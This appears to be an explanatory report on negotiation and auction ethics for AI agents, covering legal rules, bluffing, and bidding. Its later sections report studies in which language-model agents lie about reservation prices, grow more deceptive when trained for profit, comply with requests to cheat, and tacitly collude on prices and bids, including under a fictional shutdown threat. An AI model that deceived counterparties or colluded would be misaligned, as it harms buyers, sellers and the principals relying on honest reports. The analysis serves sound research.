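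These opinions conflict less than they appear to. According to the Maryland Judiciary, the California committee apparently agrees with the ABA about contracts that misstate a term both sides had already settled. The ABA lets the lawyer tell the other side about such a mistake without asking the client first, because the client was never entitled to the extra benefit. If Luban's friend, the mergers lawyer who secretly corrected a contract, was fixing this kind of mistake, the rules may have supported him more than the story suggests. The case is different when an opponent simply agrees to a bad term, because a lawyer who pointed that out would be undoing the bargain instead of recording it accurately.

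### Brokers: loyal to one side, honest with both

The law of agency applies to brokers, lawyers, and anyone else who negotiates for another person. As Perschbacher explains, a negotiator owes the principal loyalty, obedience to reasonable instructions, and ordinary care and skill. A human agent who sold the car for $6,800 to spare the buyer would break the duty of loyalty and could have to compensate the seller. But a negotiator may disregard an order to do something illegal or unethical, and may withdraw if the principal insists.

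US estate agents who belong to the National Association of Realtors, their main trade body, also accept its *Code of Ethics and Standards of Practice* (2026). Under the code, an agent's duty to promote the client's interests is "primary", but the agent must still treat all parties honestly. Agents must avoid exaggerating, misrepresenting or concealing pertinent facts about the property or the transaction. That seems stricter than the lawyers' rule, which tolerates overstatement of a client's position. The code doesn't specify whether a seller's lowest acceptable price is a pertinent fact. But it protects the client's confidential information, so if a buyer asks about that price, the agent can refuse to answer instead of lying.

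An agent doesn't have to search for hidden defects, but must disclose problems that would be reasonably apparent to someone with the expertise the agent's licence requires. The code also doesn't treat information about a serious hidden defect as confidential, so if a seller admits that the cellar floods every spring, the agent can't cite loyalty as a reason to hide it from buyers. But the agent must keep the seller's urgent need to move secret if the seller wants, because it affects how hard the seller can bargain, not what the buyer is getting.

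The code's rules on rival offers are similar. If a buyer asks and the seller approves, an agent must disclose that other offers exist. Buyers' agents must warn their clients that a seller may reveal the terms of their offer to others. A seller can thus use a real offer to push up the price, and the buyer knows that this may happen.

Brokers can also have divided loyalties. A Realtor may represent both sides of a sale only if both give informed consent, and may take payment from more than one party only if the client knows and agrees. If the payment rule applied to Meta's Muse, its user would have to know about and agree to the fee that Meta plans to charge businesses for completed sales.

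Stockbrokers have a duty called *best execution*. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, requires a broker to use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a trade, so that the customer gets as favourable a price as conditions allow. If one exchange offers 100 shares at $20.03 each and another offers them at $20.00, a broker who carelessly buys at the higher price costs the customer $3. FINRA judges the broker's effort, considering factors such as the size of the order and how easily the broker could see other prices. The rule doesn't guarantee the lowest price in the country.

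A buyer's broker does not owe the seller a duty of best execution. The seller gets $3 less if the broker does the job well, and no regulator would regard this as a harm. The seller is protected because its own broker owes it the same duty and many other buyers are competing for the shares. A lone buyer facing one seller's agent has no broker of its own and no competing sellers to turn to.

FINRA requires a firm that sells shares to a customer from its own holdings to charge a fair price, and a long-standing guideline treats a mark-up of more than about 5% as a reason for scrutiny. This rule protects customers from their own broker, whom they have reason to trust, but it doesn't limit how good a price the broker may get for them from a stranger.

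### When anyone may stay silent

Contract law covers people who have no professional code. The leading American case on silence is *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). In February 1815, the merchant Hector Organ learned that the United States and Britain had made peace. The war had cut off exports from New Orleans and pushed down the price of tobacco. Before the news was public, Organ agreed to buy 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco from Peter Laidlaw's firm. During the negotiation, a partner in the firm asked Organ whether there was any news that might raise the price. The price soon rose by 30% to 50%, and the sellers took the tobacco back.

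Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the Supreme Court that Organ had no duty to share what he knew, because both sides could have found it out. He added that neither party may say or do anything to deceive the other. The trial judge had not let the jury consider whether Organ's answer to the partner's question was deceptive, so the Court sent the case back for a jury to decide.

Later law is less tolerant of silence. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the principles in its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), which courts often follow although it isn't a statute. Under section 161, staying silent about a fact counts as asserting that the fact doesn't exist in four situations:

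- The speaker knows that an earlier statement of theirs was false or has become false.
- The other party is mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal, and silence would fall short of good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing.
- The other party misunderstands what a written contract contains or does.
- The two have a relationship of trust that entitles one to hear the fact from the other.

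If the silence misleads someone into a contract, they can usually cancel it. The second situation is the most contested, because courts have to decide what fair dealing requires. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a buyer learns from government surveys that the seller's land contains valuable minerals. The buyer may keep quiet. If the buyer had learned this by trespassing on the land, silence would count as a false assertion, even though the seller's loss would be the same.

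In *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978), the legal scholar Anthony Kronman offered an economic reason for letting people keep some information to themselves. Suppose a buyer spends $300 researching old cars and discovers that one for sale is a rare model worth $12,000. If the buyer had to tell the seller, the seller would raise the price, the buyer would have wasted the $300, and people would stop doing such research. Rare cars would then stay with owners who don't know what they have. Kronman concluded that people should be able to profit from information they spent money to get, but that the argument doesn't cover information they came across by chance.

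Kronman's argument also helps explain why the law expects more openness about faults than about hidden value. A seller who has driven a car for years learned about its failing engine without extra effort or expense, and a duty to mention it won't stop people from driving their cars. He thought owners would still investigate faults for their own reasons, even if they had to disclose what they found.

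One weakness is that information can be costly to obtain and still do little good for anyone else. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had already pointed out in 1971 that learning something slightly before everyone else may only move money from one person to another. The whole city would have heard about the peace within hours, so Organ's early start did little to get tobacco to the people who needed it. Software adds a further difficulty, because an agent that can compare thousands of past sales for a few cents spends almost nothing to learn about this car, although somebody paid to build the agent. If the cost of searching justifies silence, the justification weakens as searching gets cheaper.

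### Five tactics in the car sale

The table applies these rules to the agent selling the car. The second column shows what the rules would mean for a human lawyer selling it, and the third for a broker who follows the Realtors' standards, although that code covers only real estate. Details vary between states.

| Tactic | Lawyer | Broker | Contract law for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening at $9,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
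| Not mentioning that the seller must leave the country on Friday | Allowed | Allowed, and required if the client wants it kept secret | Allowed |
| Inventing a rival bid of $7,500 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Fraud if the buyer relies on it |
| Not mentioning a known engine fault | Depends on whether silence would assist a fraud | Must disclose | Often must disclose, especially if the buyer couldn't find the fault |
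| Keeping the benefit of the buyer's arithmetic mistake | Should correct it if it misrecords the agreed price | Should correct it | The buyer can usually cancel or correct the deal if the seller knew |

A small change of wording can turn a permitted tactic into a prohibited one. If the seller plans to travel on Friday, an agent may keep quiet about the trip, and "the seller is in no hurry" might pass as a remark about the seller's attitude. But "the seller has no plans to travel" is a false statement about something the buyer could check. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, which gives guidance on Arizona's version of the rule, sets the limit at a "specific, verifiable false claim".

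Under that test, the seller's agent may not invent a rival bid. It may say that it expects plenty of interest, because the 2006 ABA opinion treated confidence about finding alternatives as ordinary posturing. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had allegedly invented another person's offer of $10,000 a year to raise the rent.

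The law condemns a false bid more consistently than silence about a defect, even though the silence can hurt the buyer more. Suppose a car needs a $1,500 engine repair, which lowers its value to the buyer from $8,000 to $6,500. A buyer who isn't told and pays $7,600 ends up $1,100 worse off than with no deal. If the engine is sound and a false bid persuades the same buyer to pay $7,600, the buyer still comes out $400 ahead. The false bid costs the buyer no more than an honest agent could have won by waiting.

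The arithmetic mistake shows the same thing in a case where the buyer pays the same price either way. Suppose the two sides agree on $6,800 for the car and $400 for the winter tyres, but the buyer adds wrongly and writes $7,600 on the contract instead of $7,200. The seller can't knowingly keep the extra $400. The seller could keep it if the agent had bargained the buyer up to $7,600.

These rules mostly restrict how one side may gain and rarely limit how much. The ABA considered going further in a 1980 draft of the Model Rules, which had a separate section on negotiation. Perschbacher describes that section as including a duty of fairness to the other side, but the ABA dropped it before adopting the rules in 1983. The Realtors' code quotes the Golden Rule in its preamble but doesn't use it to limit what a house may sell for. Perschbacher's example of the buyer who stalled until a failing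 business halved its price was loosely based on a real case about an airline, Air West. In that case, the court found coercion because the buyer had broken an agreement by failing to set a closing date while knowing that delay threatened the seller's finances, not because of the discount alone.

Courts occasionally refuse to enforce a price because it is grossly one-sided, though they usually also want evidence that the weaker party had no real choice. Otherwise they look at how the parties behaved, partly because a judge can find out whether a rival bidder existed but seldom what the buyer would have paid. The drawback is that this approach leaves patient, well-informed bargaining almost unrestricted. An agent could open at $9,000, keep quiet about Friday, tell no lies and settle at $7,950. The buyer would get $50 of the $2,000 surplus and have no complaint under any of these rules.

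## May an AI agent bluff?

The lawyers' rules let a negotiator overstate the lowest price a client would accept. This is a form of *bluffing*, or misleading a counterparty about one's own reservation price, alternatives or intentions. An AI agent trained to be honest may be unable to do the same, because the statement is false and the agent has the true figure in its instructions. If the other side bluffs freely, the agent's principal may get a worse deal as a result. Whether an AI agent should have the lawyers' exemption depends on what, if anything, makes bluffing acceptable for people.

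### Is business like poker?

Albert Carr's "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", published in *Harvard Business Review* in 1968, defended bluffing by comparing business to a card game. Carr claimed that business people routinely break ordinary moral rules, that many of them accept this, and that anyone who refuses to join in is at a serious disadvantage. He concluded that these practices are legitimate in business. In a passage quoted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he says that a poker player may properly "bluff a friend out of the rewards of being dealt a good hand". Nobody thinks worse of the player for it, and Carr thought that business has similar "game ethics".

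*Of Dice and Men* objects that Carr treats poker as representative of all games, although only some involve bluffing. It also accuses him of confusing business as a whole with one player's view of it. Unlike a player, who has to accept the existing rules, a developer who builds thousands of negotiating agents helps decide what the rules will be.

Poker players have also chosen to play and know that bluffing is allowed, while someone who needs a car to get to work may not know how bargaining works or what its customs are. A poker bluff only affects who wins the pot, but a bluff in bargaining can prevent a deal. If the seller's agent falsely insists that $7,500 is the lowest price and the buyer can pay only $7,200, the sale fails even though both would have gained from it.

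The legal scholar James White thought bluffing was part of a negotiator's job. In *Machiavelli and the Bar*, which discusses proposed rules on truthfulness for American lawyers, White (1980) described the paradox that a negotiator has to be fair and truthful but also has to mislead the opponent. The Slaw column *The Myth of the Honest Negotiator* quotes this paradox and resolves it by defending "a small range of permitted deception" for honourable lawyers.

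Wetlaufer (1990), in *The Ethics of Lying in Negotiations*, replied that such statements are lies and that the usual excuses don't justify them. Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, also denies that business is exempt from ordinary honesty. Sherwood's example is a salesman who invents interest from other customers and falsely says that his boss opposes a discount. A lawyer who made these two claims would probably break the professional rules too, since both misstate facts. One can therefore condemn the salesman and still accept a bluff about the lowest price a seller would take.

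White's argument is weaker if a negotiator can hide a reservation price without misleading anyone about it. Clients need their negotiators to keep the figure secret, but not necessarily to state a false one.

### Did the agent invite trust?

*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* (2021) proposes judging an AI's lies by whether the AI invited the listener's trust, and doesn't try to show that bluffs aren't lies. On this account, a lie is wrong if social conventions make it reasonable for the listener to think that the speaker is offering to tell the truth. Without such conventions, the lie betrays no trust.

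The proposal's main example is a used-car dealer who says nobody could buy a car like this locally for less than $25,000, then offers it for $24,500. The customer claims to have a budget of $20,000. Both are lying, but each treats the other's figure as an opening move. If the dealer also falsely says that mechanics recently certified the airbags, the customer has good reason to believe it, so that lie is wrong.

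This test is harder to apply to software. People who discount what a car dealer says about price might believe a chatbot on every subject, and a chatbot has no facial expressions to warn them. The proposal therefore recommends surveys to find out what people expect from AI negotiators. The answers may differ between countries, and the proposal suggests that an AI agent could permissibly lie about price in the United States but not in Scandinavia, where negotiators are more likely to expect openness from the start.

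A developer that advertises its agents as honest invites buyers to trust them, probably about price too. An agent's bluff would then be wrong even under this permissive account, although a human dealer could say the same words innocently. The developer could withdraw the invitation by having each agent warn that its statements about price may be false, but the bluffs would then work mainly on buyers who missed or forgot the warning.

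### "What is the lowest you would take?"

In the car sale, the seller would accept as little as $6,000 and the buyer would pay up to $8,000. Suppose the buyer asks the seller's agent for the seller's lowest price. The agent could give a false figure, refuse to answer, say something true but selective, or disclose the limit.

| Answer | What it may cost the seller | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
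| "$7,500" | The sale, if the buyer can't pay that much, or the agent's credibility, if it later accepts less | A false limit, if the buyer believes it |
| "I don't discuss the seller's limit" | Little, if the agent always says this | Nothing, if the agent always says this |
| "Similar cars sold for about $7,500 last month" | Little, though the buyer may ask again | The going rate, if the examples are typical |
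| "$6,000" | Up to the whole $2,000 surplus | The true limit |

The seller gains $1,500 if the buyer believes the false figure and pays it. If the agent later comes down to $7,000, the buyer learns that the first "lowest price" was false and has reason to keep bargaining.

A selective answer can mislead as badly as a false one. Suppose the seller turned down $6,800 last week but must leave the country on Friday and would now take $6,000. If the agent answers the buyer's question by mentioning the rejected offer, the agent suggests that the seller's limit is above $6,800. Prices of similar cars are safer to mention because the buyer can check them, but they can also mislead if the agent picks the three highest out of twenty.

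If the seller discloses everything, the buyer can offer $6,050, which would leave the seller $950 worse off than an equal split. Disclosure by both sides may not help because, according to the trust-based proposal, each side would then insist on the other's limit and the negotiation would break down.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents built on five models bargained over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. When both agents knew both reservation prices, they almost always reached a deal, and sellers got 43% to 50% of the surplus. When only the buyer knew both prices, sellers got 62% to 68%, although economic theory predicts that their share would fall. The sellers seem to have gained by opening high, while the better-informed buyers gave way.

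These results don't show that disclosure is safe. The sellers weren't told that the buyers knew their limits, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent reveals its limit on purpose. An opponent who learns the limit can use it to press for more, as one agent did in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition. A principal may not notice the loss, because the sale still goes through. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for a user, concludes that an agreement doesn't prove that the agent represented its user faithfully.

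### How a refusal can give the answer away

Refusing to answer, which seems the natural choice for an honest agent, can reveal the limit if the agent sometimes answers. Suppose four sellers have identical cars and limits of $6,000, $6,500, $7,000 and $7,500. Buyers know these four figures but not which seller has which. The sellers' agents never lie, but they may decline to answer.

If all four decline to answer, a buyer's best guess for each seller's limit is the average, $6,750. The sellers with limits of $7,000 and $7,500 can get a higher price if the buyer knows the truth, so their agents answer. A buyer who is refused then knows that the limit is either $6,000 or $6,500 and guesses $6,250. The $6,500 seller now gains by answering too. Only the $6,000 seller still has a reason to refuse, so the buyer can infer the exact limit from the refusal.

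Agents that lie avoid this problem. The agent for the seller with a $6,000 limit can claim a limit of $7,500, as any other agent can, so buyers learn little from any of the answers.

An honest agent can avoid revealing a seller's limit through its silence by refusing to answer every time, even when the truth would help. This puts a seller whose limit really is $7,500 at a disadvantage, because the agent can't say so. The buyer's reasoning also fails if the silence has another plausible explanation, such as the seller never having set a limit. A developer could provide such an explanation by making all its agents decline the question and publishing that policy.

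An agent with this policy can still bargain hard, because an offer isn't a claim about the seller's limit. If the seller would take $6,000, "My price is $7,500" and "I'm not accepting $6,500" can still be true, but "The seller can't go below $7,500" would be false.

### What an honest agent can say that a bluffer can't

The trust-based proposal describes a dealer who truthfully says that $32,000 is the lowest possible price for a car. The customer assumes that the dealer is bluffing, offers $26,000, and leaves feeling slighted when the dealer doesn't lower the price. The proposal concludes that a chatbot that never lies can do worse than one that lies when lying is permissible.

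It supports this with an economic model called *signal jamming*. Let α be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a buyer gives to the agent's words. Exaggerating by one more dollar raises the buyer's estimate by α dollars. The company therefore gains from exaggerating until the next dollar of it costs α dollars, for example in lost reputation:

marginal cost of lying = α.

For example, suppose α is 0.5, every dollar added to the buyer's estimate of the seller's limit is worth a dollar to the seller, and exaggerating by *b* dollars costs the seller *b*²/1,000. The marginal cost is *b*/500, which reaches 0.5 at $250, so the agent exaggerates by that amount. Experienced buyers expect this and subtract $250 from whatever the agent says. The exaggeration doesn't deceive them, but it still costs the seller $62.50.

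In this example, an honest agent does worse only if buyers mistake it for a bluffer. They then subtract $250 from its true figure, which lowers their estimate by $125. If buyers know the agent is honest, they subtract nothing and the seller loses nothing.

If the customer had known that the dealer never lied, the $32,000 figure would have settled whether a sale was possible. An honest agent can also make a believable claim about a rival bid or the car's condition. Suppose a buyer would pay $8,000 for a sound car but fears a one-in-five chance of an engine fault that costs $1,500 to fix, and so will pay only $7,700. A trustworthy assurance that the engine is sound is worth $300, which the two sides can share.

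These advantages bring back the problem with refusals. If an agent always mentions genuine rival bids, buyers will infer from its silence that there are none. A workable policy might be to always answer questions about the car and never answer questions about the seller's limit.

Buyers also need a reason to believe that an agent is honest. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* (1993) argues for stable institutional arrangements that protect honest conduct, as well as strategies for individual negotiators. Someone who sells one car has little reputation to lose, but copies of the same AI model may negotiate millions of sales, and one exposed lie can make buyers doubt every copy.

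A principal can still bluff through an honest agent. A seller, for example, can tell the agent that the limit is $7,500 when it is really $6,000. The agent can protect itself by saying "the seller has told me not to go below $7,500", which is true. If the agent follows that instruction and turns down $7,000, the seller loses an offer above the real limit. But if the seller can lower the limit after every rejected offer, the bluff again carries almost no risk, so the agent should stop quoting limits that keep changing.

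### How often do AI agents bluff, and does it pay?

In practice, AI agents often mislead each other. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a language model judge agents' honesty on a scale from 0 to 4. An outright lie scored 0, a misleading but technically true claim scored 1, withholding information without misleading anyone scored 2, and greater openness scored higher. When only one agent knew both reservation prices, it averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model.

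One seller, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, would have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread. It told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30, and the buyer, who would have paid $2.64, agreed. The seller got about three-quarters of the surplus.

Models also differ in how much they lie. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises adapted from business-school negotiation courses and again had a language model identify the lies. The lie rate was about 11% for Grok 4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Many models lied more when they could negotiate only the price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% in negotiations over several issues to 50% in price bargaining. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stories about costs, urgency and outside offers are hard to check, and that an agent with only a price to discuss relies on them more.

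The evidence is mixed on whether lying gets an agent a better deal. In *PieArena*, agents that lied more than their opponents got about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus for a typical difference in lying. On the car's $2,000 surplus, that would be $38. Lying may not have caused the difference, since models that lie more may also bargain harder in other ways.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that better-informed agents misled their opponents and still got less than half of the surplus. They also report that all five models earned about half of it overall, despite differences in honesty. But the second result can't show that lying is useless, because each model bargained against a copy of itself, so any gain for one copy was a loss for the other.

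In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that competed in bidding contests deceived by default. Telling them that deception was allowed made them deceive more, but didn't help them win single-round contests. In contests with several rounds, some of the strongest models won 80% of the time without this permission and 66% with it.

Training an agent for profit may make it more deceptive. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a small model only for its share of the surplus, it got better prices and its honesty scores fell. One version trained as a seller closed far fewer deals and charged so much that its buyers, on average, paid more than their limits.

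Some of this measured dishonesty may just be aggressive pricing. In one example, a trained seller opened far above the buyer's limit and said only that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties". The judge scored its honesty as 0, although that opening message made no claim about the seller's limit.

### Do principals want their agents to deceive?

An AI agent may also bluff because its principal wants it to. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked 741 people to imagine either conducting an important negotiation themselves, such as buying a car, or programming an agent to do it. On a scale from 1 to 7, support for deceptive tactics averaged 3.86 among those who would negotiate directly and 4.17 among those who would use an agent. A smaller second study found a difference in the same direction, but that difference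 could have been due to chance.

The deception scale combined lying with withholding information and showing negative emotions to manipulate the other side. Across three studies, people supported withholding information, which included hiding one's real bottom line, more than misrepresentation (averages of 5.1 to 5.2 versus 3.5 to 3.8). Many principals may therefore be satisfied with an agent that keeps their limit secret without lying about it.

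People's support for deception by their agents also depends on how others treat them. In the third study, participants programmed an agent, negotiated for ten minutes against an opposing agent, and could then revise their choices. Support for deception fell from 4.30 to 3.99 among people who had faced a fair agent and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 among those who had faced a tough one, although the rise on its own was not statistically significant. The tough agents never lied, so even an honest agent that bargains hard may encourage deception by others.

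Principals can also get a dishonest result without asking for one. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so over-reporting earned more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. This fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, 50% when they chose examples to train it, and 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Telling an agent to "get the best price" is like setting the dial, since the seller can benefit from a bluff without having asked for one.

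When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they were not significantly more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask people. About half of the human agents refused requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they would have earned more by obeying. Köbis and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. Newer models may behave differently. Misreporting a die roll is also clearer cheating than bluffing about a price that nobody expects a negotiator to reveal.

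The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's message. A similar ban for a car sale could stop an agent from inventing a $7,500 limit, but it would need broader wording to stop the agent from mentioning last week's rejected offer of $6,800.

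## When does skilful bidding in an auction wrong anyone?

Most of the trouble with bluffing comes from what negotiators say about their limits. A bidder in an auction only has to state a price, so it has fewer chances to lie, but more people can lose out. A good bidding agent can keep a rival from winning the item or make the rival pay more for it, and it can leave the seller with less.

Suppose only Nina and Tom want a second-hand camera. Nina would pay up to $100 for it and Tom up to $90. The seller has set a *reserve*, or minimum price, of $50. The auction's rules determine how much a better agent can help Nina, and at whose expense.

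### An auction that leaves little room for skill

In a *second-price auction*, each person submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, or the reserve price if that is higher. If Nina bids $100 for a camera and Tom bids $90, Nina gets it for $90.

Nina can't do better than to bid exactly what the camera is worth to her. Let *h* be the price she must beat, which is the higher of Tom's bid and the reserve. Her bid doesn't affect *h*.

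- If *h* is below $100, a bid of $100 wins and she gains $100 − *h*. Any other winning bid gets her the same camera at the same price, and a losing bid gives up the gain.
- If *h* is above $100, a bid of $100 loses and costs her nothing. The only way to win is to bid more than *h*, and she would then pay more than the camera is worth to her.
- If *h* is exactly $100, she gains nothing whether she wins or loses.

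The same argument works for any value and any behaviour by Tom. The best agent for Nina therefore bids $100, and studying Tom's habits would not help it.

An agent can still be bad at working out what its principal wants. If a weak agent guesses that the camera is worth $80 to Nina and bids that, Tom, who values it at $90, wins it for $80 and gains $10. With a better agent bidding for Nina, Tom loses that gain, but the seller receives $90 and the camera goes to Nina, who values it more. Tom is worse off but hasn't been wronged, because he never had a claim to the camera.

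The proof assumes that each bidder knows what the item is worth to them and acts alone, and that the competing bids are real. It applies less well to something like a painting that may be a forgery, because other people's bids are evidence of what it is worth. Auctions on eBay are fairly close to the second-price format. eBay's *How bidding works* explains that a buyer enters a maximum and the site bids on their behalf up to that limit.

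### When winners pay what they bid

In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays their own bid. Nina would gain nothing by bidding $100, so she has to bid less, and how much less depends on what she expects Tom to bid.

Leave the reserve aside for a moment, and suppose each bidder knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If Tom always bids half his value, his bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. A bid of *b* dollars, up to $50, then wins with probability *b*/50. If the camera is worth *v* to Nina, her average gain is

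(*v* − *b*) × *b*/50.

This is largest when *b* is half of *v*. So if Tom bids half his value, Nina does best by bidding half of hers, and the same is true for Tom. Nina bids $50, Tom bids $45, and Nina wins with a gain of $50.

The seller gets $50 here and would have got $90 in the second-price auction. But averaged over all the values that two such bidders might have, both formats bring in $33.33, so low bids don't make the first-price format worse for sellers on average. Everyone in a first-price auction expects the others to bid below their values, so a low bid deceives nobody.

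Skill matters much more in this format. If Nina's agent predicts Tom's $45 bid from his past bids, it can offer $46 and save her $4 at the seller's expense. If Tom's agent predicts Nina's $50 bid, it can offer $51. Tom then gains $39, Nina loses the $50 she would have gained, and the camera goes to someone who values it $10 less than she does. Better prediction by one side can therefore reduce the total gain as well as redistribute it. Such prediction still seems no worse than other research into an opponent, provided that the agent worked from bids it was entitled to see and did not open the sealed envelopes.

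### The same $40 loss, allowed and forbidden

Return to the second-price auction with its $50 reserve, and suppose that Tom doesn't bid.

| What happens | Seller receives | Nina's gain | Tom's gain | US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid their true values | $90 | $10 | $0 | Allowed |
| Tom has lost interest and stays out | $50 | $50 | $0 | Allowed |
| Nina pays Tom $20 to stay out | $50 | $30 | $20 | A crime |

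The seller loses $40 whenever Tom stays out, which is bad luck if he has lost interest but *bid-rigging* if he and Nina agreed on it. The US Department of Justice uses the term *bid suppression* for an agreement among competitors not to bid. *Recurrent losers* (2026) lists three other forms that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, distinguishes: submitting bids designed to lose, taking turns to win, and dividing up customers or territories. Bidders can take turns even if they can't pay one another.

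Groups of property speculators did much the same as Nina and Tom at foreclosure auctions across the United States. According to the US Department of Justice, they paid each other not to bid, or held unofficial "knockoff" auctions among themselves. The department says an individual convicted of bid-rigging faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, and a court may order them to repay the victims.

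The seller has no right to a bid from Tom, who is free to stay at home for any reason of his own, but Tom does owe the seller a decision made independently of Nina. The US Department of Justice's *An Antitrust Primer* explains that competitive bidding works only when competitors set their prices "honestly and independently". Heath's account of competition supports the same conclusion, since he justifies contests by their benefits to outsiders, and the seller is the outsider to a contest between bidders. The payment to Tom comes out of what the seller would have gained from that contest.

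An agent told never to coordinate with other bidders could tell the two cases apart, but one told to avoid costing the seller money couldn't, because the figures are the same in both.

### Fake bids and last-second bids

Sellers can cheat too. If Tom has lost interest and Nina has entered a maximum of $100, she should get the camera for $50. If the seller's friend enters a fake bid of $95, she has to pay $95. eBay's *Shill bidding policy* forbids this. It also bars a seller's family, roommates and employees from bidding, even if they intend to buy the item, because they may know things that other bidders don't. They can still buy the item at a fixed price.

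The seller could properly have charged Nina the same $95 by setting a reserve of $95, because a reserve is a condition of sale. A fake bid is a false claim that somebody else would pay $95, like the invented rival offer for the car. One of eBay's examples of a violation is a seller who wants a minimum price and has someone place bids for him instead of using the reserve feature.

It also removes the reason to bid honestly. Nina can safely enter $100 only because a real competitor's bid sets the price. If sellers can invent a bid just below hers, she effectively pays her own bid and has to start bidding less than the item is worth to her.

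Under eBay's policy, sellers who bid on their own auctions are responsible even if they didn't know that this was shill bidding. A seller whose agent opened another account to "create interest" would probably be responsible too. Out-Law reported that eight eBay traders in New York had to pay almost $90,000 for inflating the prices of artwork, sports memorabilia and cars.

*Sniping*, or bidding in the last few seconds, looks sneaky but breaks no rule. How-To Geek's *What Is Bid Sniping on eBay and How Do I Beat It* describes it as common and allowed. Ask Dave Taylor's *Avoid snipers on eBay auctions* quotes an older eBay help page that called it "part of the eBay experience".

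Sniping, or bidding in the last seconds, works only against people who have bid less than their limit. If Tom has entered his full $90, Nina pays about $90 whenever she bids. If he has entered $60 and plans to raise it later, a last-second bid gets her the camera for about $60. The seller gets about $30 less, but Tom is no worse off, because Nina would have outbid him anyway. A sniper who valued the camera at only $80 would harm Tom, who could otherwise have won it for about $80. Even then, the sniper has not lied or colluded, and Tom could have protected himself by entering his true limit at the start.

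A marketplace can change its rules to discourage sniping, which is bidding at the last moment. Morton's (2025) *eBay Tests Extended Bidding For Trading Card Auctions* reports that in 2025 eBay began extending certain trading-card auctions by two minutes whenever someone bid in the last two minutes, as a test, and that collectors told each other this might end sniping. An agent gains little from its speed under that rule. An agent may also break a marketplace's rules just by taking part. eBay's user agreement now bars "LLM-driven bots" that lack its permission, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*.

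### Do agents learn to collude without being told?

Nina and Tom had to talk to each other to rig their auction, but software may not need to communicate to do the same. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid against each other in 300 consecutive first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both. In a single such auction, competition should push both bids up to the item's full value, since the lower bidder can gain by slightly outbidding the other. The agents couldn't exchange messages and saw only their own results and the bid they had needed to beat.

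Every agent was told to maximise its user's long-run profit and to explore different strategies. Some instructions added one true and innocent sentence saying that lower bids mean lower payments, and others added one saying that higher bids win more often. Agents told that higher bids win more often bid almost the item's full value and kept an average profit of 0.6% of it each. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments often bid far less and kept 11.5% each. For a $100 item, these profits imply that the seller received about $77 instead of about $99. The added sentence made this difference, but its size is uncertain because there were only 12 runs for each version.

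Most of the evidence is about sellers who set prices, and the losers are their customers. Fish and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two competing sellers and repeated it in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. The agents charged 1.79 on average, compared with 1.47 under ordinary competition and 1.92 under a monopolist who owned both firms.

The agents' attempts to avoid retaliation seem to be part of the cause. The pricing agents wrote themselves notes between rounds, and some of the notes included warnings against starting a price war. When the researchers went back to an earlier round and added such a warning to the notes, the next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up. Adding advice to undercut the competitor lowered it by about as much.

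This kind of coordination breaks down more easily when the agents differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents that pursued long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10% when one of them pursued only short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less information about past prices. With three sellers the excess was 36%, but with five it was only 3%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely helped customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. If these results carry over to auctions, a seller is most at risk from a few patient bidders with the same information.

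*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which five buyer agents and five seller agents all named prices and the competitive price was $90. Sellers who could message one another tried to coordinate more often but made less total profit over the session than sellers who couldn't. A message from a fictional chief executive, threatening to shut down sellers with poor margins, raised the average trade price from $90.52 to $96.26. When the sellers were instead warned that a regulator was reading their messages, the average was $86.24. When they received both messages, it was $96.16, almost the same as with the executive's threat alone.

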